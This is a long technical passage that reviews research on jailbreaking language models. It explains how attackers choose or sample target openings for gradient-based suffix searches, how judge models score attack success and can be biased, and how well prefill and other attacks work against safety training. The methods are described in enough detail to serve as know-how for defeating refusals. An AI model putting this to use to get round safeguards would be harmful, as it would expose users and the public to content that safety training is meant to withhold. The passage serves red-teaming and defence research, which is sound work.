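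| Input | Probability of opening 1 | Probability of opening 2 | Negative log of the sum | Sum of the negative logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 7.01 |
| Q | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 5.99 |

The model uses one of the two openings 90% of the time with input P and 10% of the time with input Q. The log of the summed probabilities correctly ranks P higher, but the sum of the log probabilities ranks Q higher because it heavily penalises P for making the second opening unlikely. An answer can begin in only one way, so making one opening nearly certain has to make the other rare.

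A sum of logs is right when every term has to succeed, as with Zou and colleagues' single suffix for many requests. Each request gets its own answer, so success on one doesn't prevent success on the others. They wanted a suffix that works on all the requests, not one that does very well on the first and fails on the second. Ordinary training uses the same form, since a model should learn every example.

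The difference also affects how the search proceeds. The gradient of the log of a sum is a weighted average of the gradients for the separate openings:

$$\nabla L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, \nabla \log p(o_i \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(o_i \mid x)}{\sum_j p(o_j \mid x)}$$

An opening's weight is its share of the total probability. If one opening has a loss of 5 and another a loss of 8, the first gets about 95% of the weight. The search therefore concentrates on the opening with the lowest loss, and switches if another opening's loss becomes lower.

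A longer list can help only so much, because the combined loss of *k* openings can't be more than log *k* below that of the most likely one. For the four openings in the main experiments, that limit is 1.39. A list mostly protects the attacker against having picked the wrong opening, and the results fit this. With a 20-token suffix, using four openings instead of one changed the success rate by no more than two percentage points on three of the models, but raised it from 45% to 60% on Llama-3.1.

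### Two criteria that pull apart

Zhu and colleagues generate candidate openings with models that have no refusal training, steering the output towards the style of the model under attack. They then score each candidate on two criteria.

One criterion is the rate of faithful continuations. AdvPrefix prefills the candidate, has the model finish the answer 25 times with random sampling, and counts how many answers the judge accepts. The aim is to predict how the model would continue after a successful attack, since measuring this directly would mean running the attack for every candidate. Across the four models and 50 requests, the prefilling rate correlated with the success of the eventual attack, so it can serve as a proxy. This criterion helps avoid misspecified targets.

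The other criterion is the initial loss. Choosing a target with a low initial loss helps avoid overconstrained targets only to the extent that the loss predicts how easy the attack will be. The previous section gave reasons to doubt that it does so for close alternatives.

The criteria often conflict because of length. A longer opening commits the model to more of the answer, so the model is more likely to continue faithfully. But each extra token adds to the loss. Zhu and colleagues settle the conflict with a weighted score, in which *r* is the rate of faithful continuations, *L*₀ the initial loss and *w* the weight:

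$$\text{score} = w \log r - L_0$$

Suppose candidate A has a rate of 0.8 and an initial loss of 12, and candidate B has a rate of 0.4 and an initial loss of 5. (These numbers are also invented.)

| Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −16.5 | −23.3 | A |
| 5 | −13.1 | −9.6 | B |

A produces faithful answers twice as often as B, but at the start it is about 1,100 (*e*⁷) times less likely. With a weight of *w*, doubling the rate of faithful answers makes up for a probability that is 2<sup>*w*</sup> times smaller. This factor is about a million at weight 20 and 32 at weight 5. A and B tie at a weight of about 10.

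With a weight of 1, the score is the logarithm of the chance that the model, without any attack, would begin with this opening and continue faithfully. Zhu and colleagues used a weight of 20 throughout, after tuning it on separate data, so the initial loss counts for very little. That makes sense if a good search will remove most of the loss anyway, and they suggest that a stronger search would allow even more weight on the rate of faithful continuations.

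A high weight also magnifies errors in the measured rate. With 25 samples, a true rate of 0.4 will often be measured as 0.3 or 0.5. At weight 20, measuring 0.5 instead of 0.4 raises the score by about 4.5, as much as making the opening 87 times more likely. Some candidates will therefore be selected by luck, and their true rates will be lower than measured.

The selection has to run once for each model and request. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which compares AdvPrefix with a different objective, reports that this takes about five minutes per request on two H100 GPUs.

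### Results

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 requests from AdvBench. They ran GCG four times on each request for each model, always for the same number of steps, and used a judge model to decide whether the answer was complete and faithful. In two of the settings, GCG added a suffix of 20 or 40 tokens to the request. In the third, it generated the whole 40-token prompt, and the request did not appear in the input. The table gives success with the standard opening, then with one selected opening.

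| Model | 20-token suffix | 40-token suffix | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 13.0% → 24.0% | 26.1% → 38.6% | 42.1% → 72.6% |
| Llama-3 | 12.8% → 54.6% | 16.4% → 69.7% | 14.1% → 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 16.8% → 45.0% | 16.5% → 53.5% | 47.0% → 58.9% |
| Gemma-2 | 11.2% → 42.0% | 9.5% → 51.0% | 7.4% → 51.2% |

The selected opening did better in every cell. The largest of the twelve increases was from 14.1% to 79.5%, which *AdvPrefix* reports in its abstract, including in the version that appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. In the same setting, Llama-3.1 gained only 12 points because the standard opening already succeeded on 47% of attempts, leaving less room for improvement. The selected opening almost eliminated Llama-3.1's incomplete answers, which fell from 11% to 0.7%, but unfaithful answers stayed at 39%. Averaged over the four models, success with a whole prompt rose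 from about 28% to 66%.

How much of the gain came from ease, and how much from fidelity? The failure types allow a rough answer. An attack first has to get past a direct refusal, and then the answer has to be complete and faithful. Multiplying the two rates gives the success rate. For the 20-token suffix they work out as follows:

| Model | Attempts that got past refusal | Share of those that were complete and faithful |
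|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 28% → 30% | 47% → 80% |
| Llama-3 | 54% → 76% | 24% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1 | 52% → 82% | 32% → 55% |
| Gemma-2 | 96% → 83% | 12% → 51% |

On every model, the second rate grew by a larger factor than the first. On Gemma-2, the selected openings were harder to force than the standard one, with direct refusals rising from 4% to 17%, but success still almost quadrupled. An attacker who chose targets by loss alone would have kept the standard opening. Although low initial loss is half of AdvPrefix's selection rule, its main effect in these experiments was to find targets that kept the intended meaning, rather than easier targets.

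A stronger search does little to improve attack success when the model can produce the target without answering the request. Lengthening the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens lowered the final loss for both kinds of opening. Success on the three newer models barely changed with the standard opening but rose by 9 to 15 points with the selected one.

The pattern was similar with AutoDAN, a different search method that produced 200-token prompts. Success rose from 5% to 78% on Llama-3, but only from 51% to 60% on Llama-3.1.

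In these tables, an answer counts as a success if it is on topic, detailed and realistic, even if it is not dangerous. Zhu and colleagues report that none of the answers contained materially harmful information beyond what is already on the internet. They also had a judge compare the answers with those of a model without refusal training. Answers obtained with the standard opening were judged more harmful than the other model's about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 50% for answers obtained with selected openings.

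### How good was the judge?

All of this depends on a judge that can recognise incomplete and unfaithful answers, which the usual judges often couldn't do. Zhu and colleagues labelled 800 answers by hand (50 requests, four models and four runs) and compared their labels with the verdicts of the judges from the HarmBench and JailbreakBench test suites and of StrongReject, whose scores they converted to yes or no. They then wrote their own instructions for a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, telling it to check completeness and faithfulness and to give its reasoning before its verdict. They also prefilled its answer with an affirmative phrase so that it wouldn't refuse to assess unpleasant text. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the hand labels.

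| Judge | All four models | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 86.6% | 93.5% | 76.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 93.0% | 77.0% |
| StrongReject | 89.3% | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues' judge | 91.8% | 94.0% | 86.0% |

The three existing judges never counted a direct refusal as a success. Their errors came from incomplete and unfaithful answers, which Llama-2 rarely gave and Gemma-2 gave most of the time. On Gemma-2, about 10% of the attacks actually succeeded, and the worst overestimate was close to 40%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the developers of these judges had mostly seen answers from older models, which either refuse or comply.

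Agreement rates make a judge look better than it is when successes are rare. If only 10% of Gemma-2's answers were successes, a judge that rejected everything would agree with the labels 90% of the time, which is better than any judge in the table. StrongReject also had a small advantage, because Zhu and colleagues picked its cut-off to fit these same 800 answers. Their own judge is probably still the best of the four, but it is far from perfect on the model where the distinction matters most.

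A more serious problem is that the same judge selected the openings and scored the results. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of sarcastic answer as faithful, openings that lead to such answers are more likely to be selected, and the final score will count the same mistake as a success. The hand labels don't settle this, because all 800 labelled answers came from attacks with the standard opening, not the openings the judge had helped to choose.

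Zhu and colleagues rescored the whole-prompt results with the other three judges and report similar relative gains. Success rose in every case, but the relative gains varied more than that description suggests. On Llama-3, success rose from 28% to 82% according to HarmBench, from 38% to 82% according to JailbreakBench and from 15% to 84% according to StrongReject. It therefore roughly doubled under JailbreakBench and grew almost sixfold under StrongReject, mainly because the more lenient judges had already accepted many answers to the standard opening. On Llama-3.1, the gains ranged from 6 to 21 percentage points.

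These judges had no part in the selection, so the improvement can't be due only to one judge's quirks. But different judges may make the same mistakes. For example, all three existing judges accepted the gardening answer, which only the new one rejected. Hand-labelling a few hundred answers to selected openings would have been a better check. I think the gains on Llama-3 and Gemma-2 are too large to disappear under such a check, but the 12-point gain on Llama-3.1 might.

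### Does safety training fail on unseen openings?

The newer models often produced the standard opening and then corrected themselves, as if developers had trained them to recover from that particular phrase. The selected openings avoided this self-correction. Zhu and colleagues infer that such safety training doesn't generalise to openings it did not include.

An earlier paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), gives a reason to expect this. It compared chat models with the versions that had not had safety training, and found that the two differed mainly in the first few tokens of their answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when the researchers prefilled its answers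 with "I apologize, but I cannot". So a model can look safe even if safety training has taught it little more than how to begin its answers.

They also explain why this happens. People who write training examples don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, developers reward or penalise the model's own answers, so a model that always begins with a refusal never practises recovering from any other opening. To teach it to recover, developers have to write the bad openings themselves, and they can write only a limited number.

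The inference about generalisation is plausible, but *AdvPrefix* doesn't prove it. Zhu and colleagues didn't know which openings the developers had trained on, and they say only that developers "might" have used the standard one. Selection would also produce a gain without that training, because it picks, for each model and request, an opening that the model has already continued faithfully in a trial. The best of many candidates will usually work better than one fixed phrase.

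Results on Llama-2 suggest that this matters. Meta released the model a few days before Zou and colleagues published GCG, so it probably did not train the model against the GCG opening specifically. Yet in the whole-prompt setting, 58% of Llama-2's answers were unfaithful under the standard opening, compared with 25% under the selected one. The request was missing from the input in that setting, which may explain some of the unfaithful answers. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model to recover from different sets of openings, then test every copy on every set. If each copy resisted only its own set, the inference would be right.

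Whatever the cause, a failed attack on a badly chosen target does not show that a model is robust. A tester who attacked Gemma-2 with the standard opening would have seen about 90% of attempts fail, and doubling the suffix length would have seemed to confirm the result. With a better opening, the same search succeeded half the time.

### Training on more varied openings

The obvious defence is to train models to refuse after many different openings, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the openings they selected. Qi and colleagues had already tried a similar method, training models on examples that begin as harmful answers and then turn into refusals. They report that this often made models more robust to common attacks. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) includes figures for what appears to be the same method on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The success rate of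 prefilling fell from 23.0% to 0.8%, and the success rate of GCG fell from 51.0% to 1.6%.

These effects are large, but the model is old and the GCG baseline is unstable, with a standard deviation of 43 points. More importantly, if GCG targeted the standard opening, as it normally does, the 1.6% has the problem that the Gemma-2 example illustrates. It shows only that the trained model resists one target, and a selected opening might do better.

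*INSEP* (2026), a defence designed mainly against people who edit a model's weights to remove its refusals, is tested on openings that were absent from training, which is an improvement. During training, it draws a new opening for each harmful request at every step from a pool of 86, which range from formal to terse and include headings and numbered lists. A model that had only memorised these openings would fail the test. But the training and test openings were all written in advance, whereas AdvPrefix searches for the openings that a particular model handles worst.

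Another approach is to have models write the bad openings, much as AdvPrefix does when it collects candidates. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) applies this to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. A model with weak safety training writes the start of an unsafe line of thought, and the model being trained gets a high reward only if it abandons that line and answers safely. For harmless requests, the supplied thinking is overcautious and the model has to overcome that caution, so it can't do well by refusing everything. The paper reports that the model also recovers from flawed thinking in ordinary use, when it writes all of its thinking itself.

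Even a model that recovers from every bad opening could fail later in the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces this weakness to a model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has already taken. It demonstrates attacks that insert harmful text partway through an answer. It calls deeper safety training "helpful but incomplete" and proposes training models to recover from harmful text inserted where it does the most damage.

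Developers of open models have not solved the problem. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 kinds of prefilled opening on 50 such models and got harmful answers from all of them, although some reasoning models resisted better. They counted a request as a success if any of several attempts worked, which favours the attacker, but most models resisted much better over the same number of attempts without prefilling. Prefilling is also easier than what AdvPrefix does, because an attacker who can only type a prompt still has to make the model produce the opening.

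None of this shows whether training on varied openings would stop an attacker who chooses the opening afterwards. Testing that would require training the model first, running the selection again on the trained model, and attacking it with the new openings. A different judge from the one used in the selection should score the results, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. If the selection could then find only openings with a very high loss or a low rate of faithful continuations, the training would have removed the good targets, and a failed attack would be real evidence of robustness.

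## Taking the target from the model's own answers

Before the search begins, AdvPrefix picks an opening from candidates that other models wrote. An attacker can also let the model under attack write the target. Xiu, Zeng and colleagues do this repeatedly in *Dynamic Target Attack* (October 2025), replacing the target as the search changes what the model tends to write. They revised the method in 2026 and renamed it the Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack. They report that the revised attack succeeded on every test request with each of 40 open models.

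### Why a sampled target usually starts out likelier

If a tester samples a model's answers, each text appears about as often as its probability implies. In the library example, a thousand samples would include "The library is closed on Monday" about once and the misleading sentence on shorter hours about 200 times. The tester therefore mostly sees wordings with a low target loss, without having to think of them, but still has to check their meaning.

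A sampled target may be no likelier than a handwritten one, because a person might happen to write the model's most likely wording. But "Sure, here is" is unlikely to be that wording for a model trained to refuse. In one example from the October paper, the standard target had a loss of 52.63 before the search and 39.07 after it. A target sampled from the model started at 36.68, already likelier than the standard target after its search, and a few steps of search brought it down to 28.03. Xiu and colleagues describe the sampled target's initial log-probability as 1.4 times higher, which understates the difference, because a gap of 15.95 in loss makes the sampled target about eight million times as likely. This is a single example, and the losses are totals, so a difference in target length could explain part of the gap.

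A model that refuses a request will mostly produce refusals, which are useless as targets. Xiu and colleagues therefore sample at a high temperature, which evens out the probabilities of the next token. Doubling the temperature replaces the ratio between any two of these probabilities with its square root, so a token that was 81 times less likely than another becomes only 9 times less likely. A higher temperature produces more harmful answers but also more garbled ones, and the sample no longer shows what the model typically writes.

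They compared four temperatures, allowing at most 30 rounds of attack. The highest reached 100% success and the others 95% to 98%. The highest was also the fastest, with more than 80% of requests succeeding within two rounds. The lower temperatures did worse even though they produce likelier targets, which have lower loss, so finding an answer worth targeting seems to matter at least as much as a low target loss.

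### The cycle

In each round of the revised attack, the program samples a batch of answers to the request plus the current suffix. It discards answers that are empty or very repetitive, has a judge model score the rest, and picks the best. The first 20 tokens of that answer become the target, and a short search adjusts the suffix to lower their loss. The model then writes one new answer at an ordinary temperature, and the judge scores it. If the score is high enough, the attack stops. Otherwise the program samples a new batch and picks a new target. It samples more answers when none is harmful enough, and lengthens the suffix when results don't improve for several rounds.

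The attack samples repeatedly because every change to the suffix also changes which answers are likely. An answer that the model would almost never write in the first round may be fairly common by the eighth. In one published run on Llama-3, the targets picked in the first two rounds still read as refusals, and in the seventh round the model's own answer was a plain refusal. In the eighth round, the sample included a harmful answer and the model complied.

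The early targets in that run are puzzling, since the program is supposed to reject candidates that aren't harmful enough. Either the threshold is low or the judge scored some refusals as harmful.

### How relevance enters the choice

The October version scored each candidate *r* with a harmfulness classifier *J* and picked the highest score:

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r} J(r)$$

This rule makes no reference to the request. An answer about something equally forbidden but unrelated would do just as well.

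The revision uses GPT-4o as the judge and has it score each candidate from 0 to 1 on five dimensions: harmfulness *H*, relevance to the request *R*, usefulness *U*, non-refusal *A* and coherence *C*. The candidate's total is a weighted sum:

$$\Phi(r) = \lambda_H H + \lambda_R R + \lambda_U U + \lambda_A A + \lambda_C C$$

The program picks the candidate with the highest total score among those that reach a minimum harmfulness score and pass the test for empty and repetitive text. Relevance has no minimum, so a candidate that loses points for being off topic can make them up on the other measures.

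Suppose a chatbot must not reveal any opening hours, which stand in for harmful content here, and a tester asks when the library opens. One sampled answer gives the library's hours vaguely and with some hesitation, and another gives the museum's hours in full. The scores below are invented. The weights, 0.4 for harmfulness and 0.15 for each of the other dimensions, are the ones Xiu and colleagues use to score the final answers.

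| Sampled answer | Harmfulness | Relevance | Usefulness | Non-refusal | Coherence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library's hours, vague | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Museum's hours, in full | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The program would aim at the museum's hours. This result is quite possible because the judge's instructions require it to score each dimension in isolation. Under those instructions, a confident answer can be off topic and still count as non-refusing. When the judge scores harmfulness, it is given only the answer, not the request. A minimum relevance score would be an easy fix, since the program already has a minimum for harmfulness.

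Some fidelity can also be lost after the target is chosen. The judge scores the whole sampled answer, but the search forces only its first 20 tokens, and the model may continue differently from there.

### What the attack achieved

The 40 models came from 12 families and had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. In this test the attack could run for as many rounds as it needed, and it eventually succeeded on every request with every model, taking 13.7 rounds on average. For 31 of the models, half the requests took fewer than ten rounds, but one request on one model took 926. As Xiu and colleagues acknowledge, these figures measure how many rounds success required, since the success rate no longer distinguishes between models. The number of rounds depended on more than model size. Among eleven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it ranged from 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B to 55 for Gemma-7B.

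For comparison with other attacks, the dynamic attack was limited to 30 rounds of 10 search steps, and the others had 300 steps. The dynamic attack averaged 98.8% across four models. The best baseline in the main comparison was I-GCG, a variant of GCG with a more explicit opening, which averaged 53.2%. COLD-Attack, which adjusts a continuous version of the suffix before converting it to tokens, averaged 47.0%, AdvPrefix 29.0% and GCG 25.5%.

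These baseline figures look very different from those in the October paper, which gave each attack its recommended settings and used three other judges. Both versions tested Llama-3-8B on AdvBench requests:

| Attack | October: GPTFuzzer | October: GPT-4 | October: Llama Guard | 2026: five-part score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 25% | 47% | 56% | 42% |
| I-GCG | 20% | 85% | 94% | 15% |
| COLD-Attack | 43% | 64% | 56% | 35% |
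| AdvPrefix | 75% | 93% | 87% | 25% |
| Dynamic attack | 92% | 98% | 94% | 100% |

AdvPrefix's success rate fell from at least 75% to 25%. The revision gave it 300 search steps instead of its usual 1,000 and also changed the judge, so either change could explain the drop. In the October figures, I-GCG's success rate was 20% under one judge and 94% under another, so the judge alone can make a large difference.

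The revised comparison also leaves out the strongest baseline from October, which combines a handwritten prompt template with random search. Averaged over five models on AdvBench, that attack scored 88%, 94% and 89% with the three judges, and the dynamic attack scored 91%, 89% and 87%, which is practically a tie. On HarmBench, the dynamic attack was ahead by 7 and 15 points with two of the judges and behind by 2 with the third. The 53.2% is therefore a poor measure of what older attacks can achieve.

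COLD-Attack is the most informative baseline, because the dynamic attack adjusts its suffix in much the same way. The rise from 47.0% to 98.8% may still not come only from the target, because the dynamic attack also samples and scores dozens of extra answers in every round and can change the length of its suffix.

On Llama-3, the attack's suffixes averaged about three tokens, compared with 20 for the baselines, and often read as ordinary phrases. Xiu and colleagues think the suffixes work through their meaning rather than through an exact sequence of tokens. If so, the attack rewords the request as well as the target. For example, adding "in the story" to "Tell me when the library opens" makes it a different question, which a model might answer more readily. An experimenter could measure how far the suffix alone changes the topic by scoring an unforced model's answers to the same suffixed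 requests.

### Scoring success with the measure that chose the target

The same judge, with the same instructions, scores the candidates during the attack and the answers at the end. An answer counts as a success if

$$0.4H + 0.15(R + U + A + C) \ge 0.6$$

An answer can pass without scoring high on all five dimensions, contrary to what Xiu and colleagues write. An answer with full marks for harmfulness, non-refusal and coherence gets 0.70 even if it scores zero for both relevance and usefulness. An entirely harmless answer with full marks on the other four dimensions gets exactly 0.60, which is also enough to pass. These cases may be rare, and the successful answers did score well on all five dimensions on average, but those averages come from the same judge.

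Only the dynamic attack used this judge to choose its targets, so only its targets lean towards answers that the judge overrates. Xiu and colleagues point out that they scored every attack with the same judge, so none benefited from a more lenient one, but that doesn't remove this bias. The original tests of AdvPrefix had the same flaw, although AdvPrefix finished choosing its targets before the search began.

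Random errors by the judge also accumulate when an attack stops at the first success. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, independently each time. An attack that never works would still appear to succeed on 26% of requests within 30 rounds, on 98% within 402 rounds (the longest that any request took on GPT-OSS-20B), and on 100% with unlimited rounds. Most requests needed far fewer than 402 rounds, so such errors can't explain most of the successes. They could explain some of the successes on the hardest requests, without which the success rate would be high but not perfect.

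A second version of the attack, which uses GCG for the search, tests the current suffix on the batch of candidate answers for the next target instead of generating a separate answer. One high-scoring answer among dozens is therefore enough for success.

Xiu and colleagues made two checks that don't depend on the judge. They compared some of its verdicts with their own and found them consistent, but don't give a sample size or a rate of agreement. They also measured how far each answer could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses well. The judge had rejected most of the highly compressible answers. This suggests that the judge can recognise repetition, but compression wouldn't distinguish a fluent answer about the museum from one about the library.

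The October results give some reassurance about harmfulness. That version apparently used GPTFuzzer to choose its targets, and GPT-4 and Llama Guard then scored the same attacks. If choosing targets this way had inflated GPTFuzzer's scores, the other two judges should have given clearly lower ones. Their scores were only slightly lower on average on AdvBench, and they were higher on HarmBench. There were exceptions, such as Qwen-2.5 on AdvBench, where GPTFuzzer counted 81% of attacks as successes and GPT-4 only 59%. But all three judges mainly assessed whether an answer was unsafe, so their agreement is weak evidence that it answered the request.

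An independent judge would help most with that question. It should be a different model with different instructions, and it should reject any answer that isn't about the request, however harmful. People could then label a sample of the answers that passed, since the new judge will have its own faults. Generating a fixed number of fresh answers from each finished suffix would also help, because the current score can't distinguish a suffix that works nine times out of ten from one that produced a single lucky answer. The dynamic attack would probably still beat GCG and COLD-Attack under such a test, because the October judges also scored it far above both on most models, but it is less likely to still reach 100% on all 40 models.

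### Forced wording and transfer between models

An attacker who can't run the model under attack has to build the input on another model and hope that it transfers. It often doesn't, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute in *Guiding not Forcing* to two features of the standard target.

One is the response pattern. Let *a* be the prescribed opening and *a*′ the opening that the model would really use if it complied. Yang and colleagues define the cost of forcing the pattern as the difference between the two losses:

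$$L_{\text{pattern}} = L(a) - L(a')$$

Taking the target from the model's own answers reduces this difference by changing *a*. Yang and colleagues instead keep *a* and change *a*′ by telling the model in plain words to start its answer with the prescribed opening. If the model complies, it will tend to use that opening.

The other is the target's later tokens, which often contain only formatting. When Yang and colleagues asked for numbered steps, Llama-3 and Gemma tended to put "Step 1" in bold after a blank line, while Llama-2 wrote it in plain text. A search that forces one of these styles wastes effort on formatting the attacker doesn't care about, and may make the input too specific to one model. They therefore compute the loss over only the first few tokens, two in the main experiment.

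They optimised one piece of text on 20 requests and tested it on 200. They measured transfer on seven other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and used the HarmBench classifier to judge success. The table gives average success over three runs.

| Change to the attack | Built on Llama-3: same model | Built on Llama-3: other models | Built on Llama-2: same model | Built on Llama-2: other models |
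|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% | 20.5% |
| Drop the tail | 25.8% | 14.1% | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| State the opening | 51.0% | 44.8% | 81.7% | 49.3% |
| Both | 85.2% | 50.3% | 77.8% | 49.9% |

Stating the opening in the input accounts for most of the improvement in transfer. Dropping the tail without stating the opening didn't help, and on Llama-2 it cut success by more than half. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the attack still forcing the response pattern. Another possible reason is that two tokens are a misspecified target, like the single word "Sure". When the input also states the full opening, the two tokens no longer have to specify the meaning by themselves.

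The tail of the target mattered most for transfer to models with strong refusal training. When the opening was stated in the input, extending the loss from two tokens to the whole target lowered the success rate of Llama-3 attacks on Llama-2 from 21% to 2.5%, while transfer to Qwen2 stayed at about 87%. These numbers are rough, since success on Llama-3 itself fell to 71.8% in the same series, but the table gives 51.0%, with a standard deviation of 25 points, for what seems to be the same setup. Even the best version rarely transferred to the most resistant models, reaching 10.7% on Gemma and 13.5% on GPT-4.

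The judge played no part in building these inputs, so the scoring isn't circular. But the experiment changed the input and the target together, and the input had the larger effect. The result shows that a mismatch between the target and the model's preferred answer hinders the attack, but not that a different target would have removed the problem equally well.

The study also gives a standard for judging how natural a target is. When Llama-3 answered harmless requests, the first ten tokens of its answers had an average loss of 0.04 to 0.24 per token. The sampled target in the October example had a total loss of 36.68, or about 1.8 per token if it was 20 tokens long, as in the revised attack. So a target sampled at a high temperature may be much more likely than "Sure, here is" and still be far from anything the model would normally write.

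Natural targets could even make transfer worse, because 20 tokens sampled from one model will include some of its formatting patterns. In the October paper, Xiu and colleagues built attacks with Llama-3-8B that succeeded on 85% of requests to Llama-3-70B, more than 25 points above the other methods. But these two models come from the same family and probably share many of those patterns. A better test would be to build attacks on Llama, once with a sampled target and once with a neutral one, and try both on Gemma or Qwen.

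### Changing nothing but the target

Ben-Tov and Sharif changed one thing at a time, so their comparison isolates the effect of the target better than either of these studies. Their default targets were affirmative openings that another language model had written for each request. They replaced these with text from a modified copy of Gemma-3-12B, in which the internal direction associated with refusing had been removed. The copy should otherwise behave much like the original, so its answer approximates what the original would write if it complied. The first 20 tokens of that answer became the new target.

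For each kind of target, they ran the attack three times on each of 15 requests, producing 45 suffixes. They appended each suffix to 100 other requests and scored the answers with a version of StrongREJECT, a judge they had not used to choose the targets. The gain of more than half in the median score comes from these suffixes, each built from a single request. When they built each suffix from ten requests, the median was about 2.9 times that of the default targets.

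This confirms, on one model and without circular scoring, that natural targets improve the attack, but it doesn't confirm the size of the gain that Xiu and colleagues report. Ben-Tov and Sharif took each target once from a modified copy of the model and kept it for the whole search, so they didn't test repeated sampling. They also measured how well a suffix worked on new requests, while Xiu and colleagues measured whether it ever worked on the request it was built for.

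The reason for the gain is also uncertain, because the comparison measured success but not how easy the targets were to force. The model may have been more likely to produce the copy's answers from the start. Those answers may also have made it more likely to carry on with the task once it had begun, which was the main benefit of the openings that AdvPrefix selected. Measuring each target's initial loss and rate of faithful continuations would help to separate these explanations.

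In the tests with single requests, two changes to the input had larger effects than using the natural target. One was starting the search from a handwritten instruction to answer affirmatively, which more than doubled the median score but made results vary more between runs. The instruction resembles the one that accounted for most of the effect in Yang and colleagues' work.

On Gemma-3, the handwritten template behind the strong October baseline did better than any change of target. With a row of exclamation marks in place of an optimised suffix, the template scored 72%, compared with 2% for the same exclamation marks without it. Optimising the suffix for a single request added at most about six points more.

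## Aiming at a class of outputs instead of one string

A target sampled from the model's own answers is still one particular text. The dynamic attack changes its target every round, but within a round it rewards only inputs that make that round's 20 target tokens more likely. An attacker who would accept many different answers could instead describe what makes an answer acceptable and search for an input that leads to any such answer. This avoids having to choose a wording, but it requires a test that decides which answers count.

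### ARCA: searching for the input and the output together

The idea is slightly older than GCG. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, wanted to find failures that nobody had thought to write down, such as a polite prompt that gets an insulting continuation. Their method, ARCA, treats the output as a second unknown. It looks for an input *x* and an output *y* that together get a high score *φ*(*x*, *y*), on the condition that the model produces *y* from *x* under greedy decoding. A search can't follow a gradient through that condition, so ARCA replaces it with the target loss:

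$$\max_{x,\,y} \; \phi(x, y) - \lambda L(x, y)$$

The constant *λ* sets how much the loss counts against the score. A fixed target is the special case in which *φ* is 1 for one string and 0 for every other.

ARCA changes one token at a time, in the input or the output. The gradient shows how a new output token would affect the tokens after it, but not how likely the model is to write that token, and the gradient for the last token is zero. ARCA computes that likelihood exactly with only one run of the model, whereas AutoPrompt relies on the gradient alone.

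To find insults, Jones and colleagues scored each word separately. Let *t*(*v*) be the probability, according to a toxicity classifier, that the token *v* is toxic when it stands alone. Then

$$\phi(x, y) = \sum_{i} \log\bigl(1 - t(x_i)\bigr) + \sum_{i} \log t(y_i)$$

The first sum rewards clean words in the input and the second rewards toxic words in the output. A pair counted as a success if every input token had a toxicity below 0.01 and at least one output token had a toxicity above 0.5.

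On GPT-2 and GPT-J, two models without refusal training, ARCA found such pairs at every combination of input and output length that Jones and colleagues tried, while AutoPrompt found none. The gap was much narrower when the output was fixed. For three-token strings that at least one method could elicit from GPT-2, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%. Leaving the output open gives a search more ways to succeed, but the search must choose output tokens well to benefit.

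A score like this can be high when the intended meaning is absent. Suppose "stupid" has a toxicity of 0.9 and "is" and "not" have 0.01 each (invented numbers). The outputs "is stupid" and "not stupid" then both score log 0.01 + log 0.9 = −4.71, and both pass the success test because one word is above 0.5. "Stupid stupid" scores much higher, at −0.21, although it isn't about anyone. Word order doesn't affect a sum, so swapping the insulter and the target leaves the score unchanged. Insults that contain no toxic word score low.

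Jones and colleagues used the same kind of score to look for French prompts that a model continues in English. They found, for example, that GPT-2 continued "faire affluent lieu versdu" with "is of the poor". That prompt contains French words and one run-together fragment, but it isn't a French sentence. A search for German prompts returned "bis albeit", whose second word is English. They acknowledge that some of the prompts are ungrammatical. When searching for insults, they also added a term for natural-sounding text and fixed the first words of the prompt, because the score alone often led to unnatural pairs.

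A more sophisticated score is not necessarily more reliable. Jones and colleagues did not use a neural toxicity classifier directly in the objective because ARCA found outputs that fooled the classifier without being toxic. A word-level score is cruder, but its mistakes are easy to predict. The attacks below use a far larger neural judge directly in the objective.

### REINFORCE: maximising the average score of sampled answers

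*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, from February 2025, makes the input the only unknown again. It looks for the input whose answers get the highest average score *R* from a judge:

$$\max_{x} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[R(y)] = \max_{x} \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

If the judge only says yes or no, then *R* is 1 for answers in the accepted class *A* and 0 for all others. The rejected answers drop out of the sum, and each accepted answer contributes its full probability:

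$$\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, R(y) = \sum_{y \in A} p(y \mid x) = P(A \mid x)$$

This is the sum inside the ideal objective from the discussion of AdvPrefix. In the library example, a judge that accepts only the three "closed" sentences gives an average score of 0.013, their combined probability.

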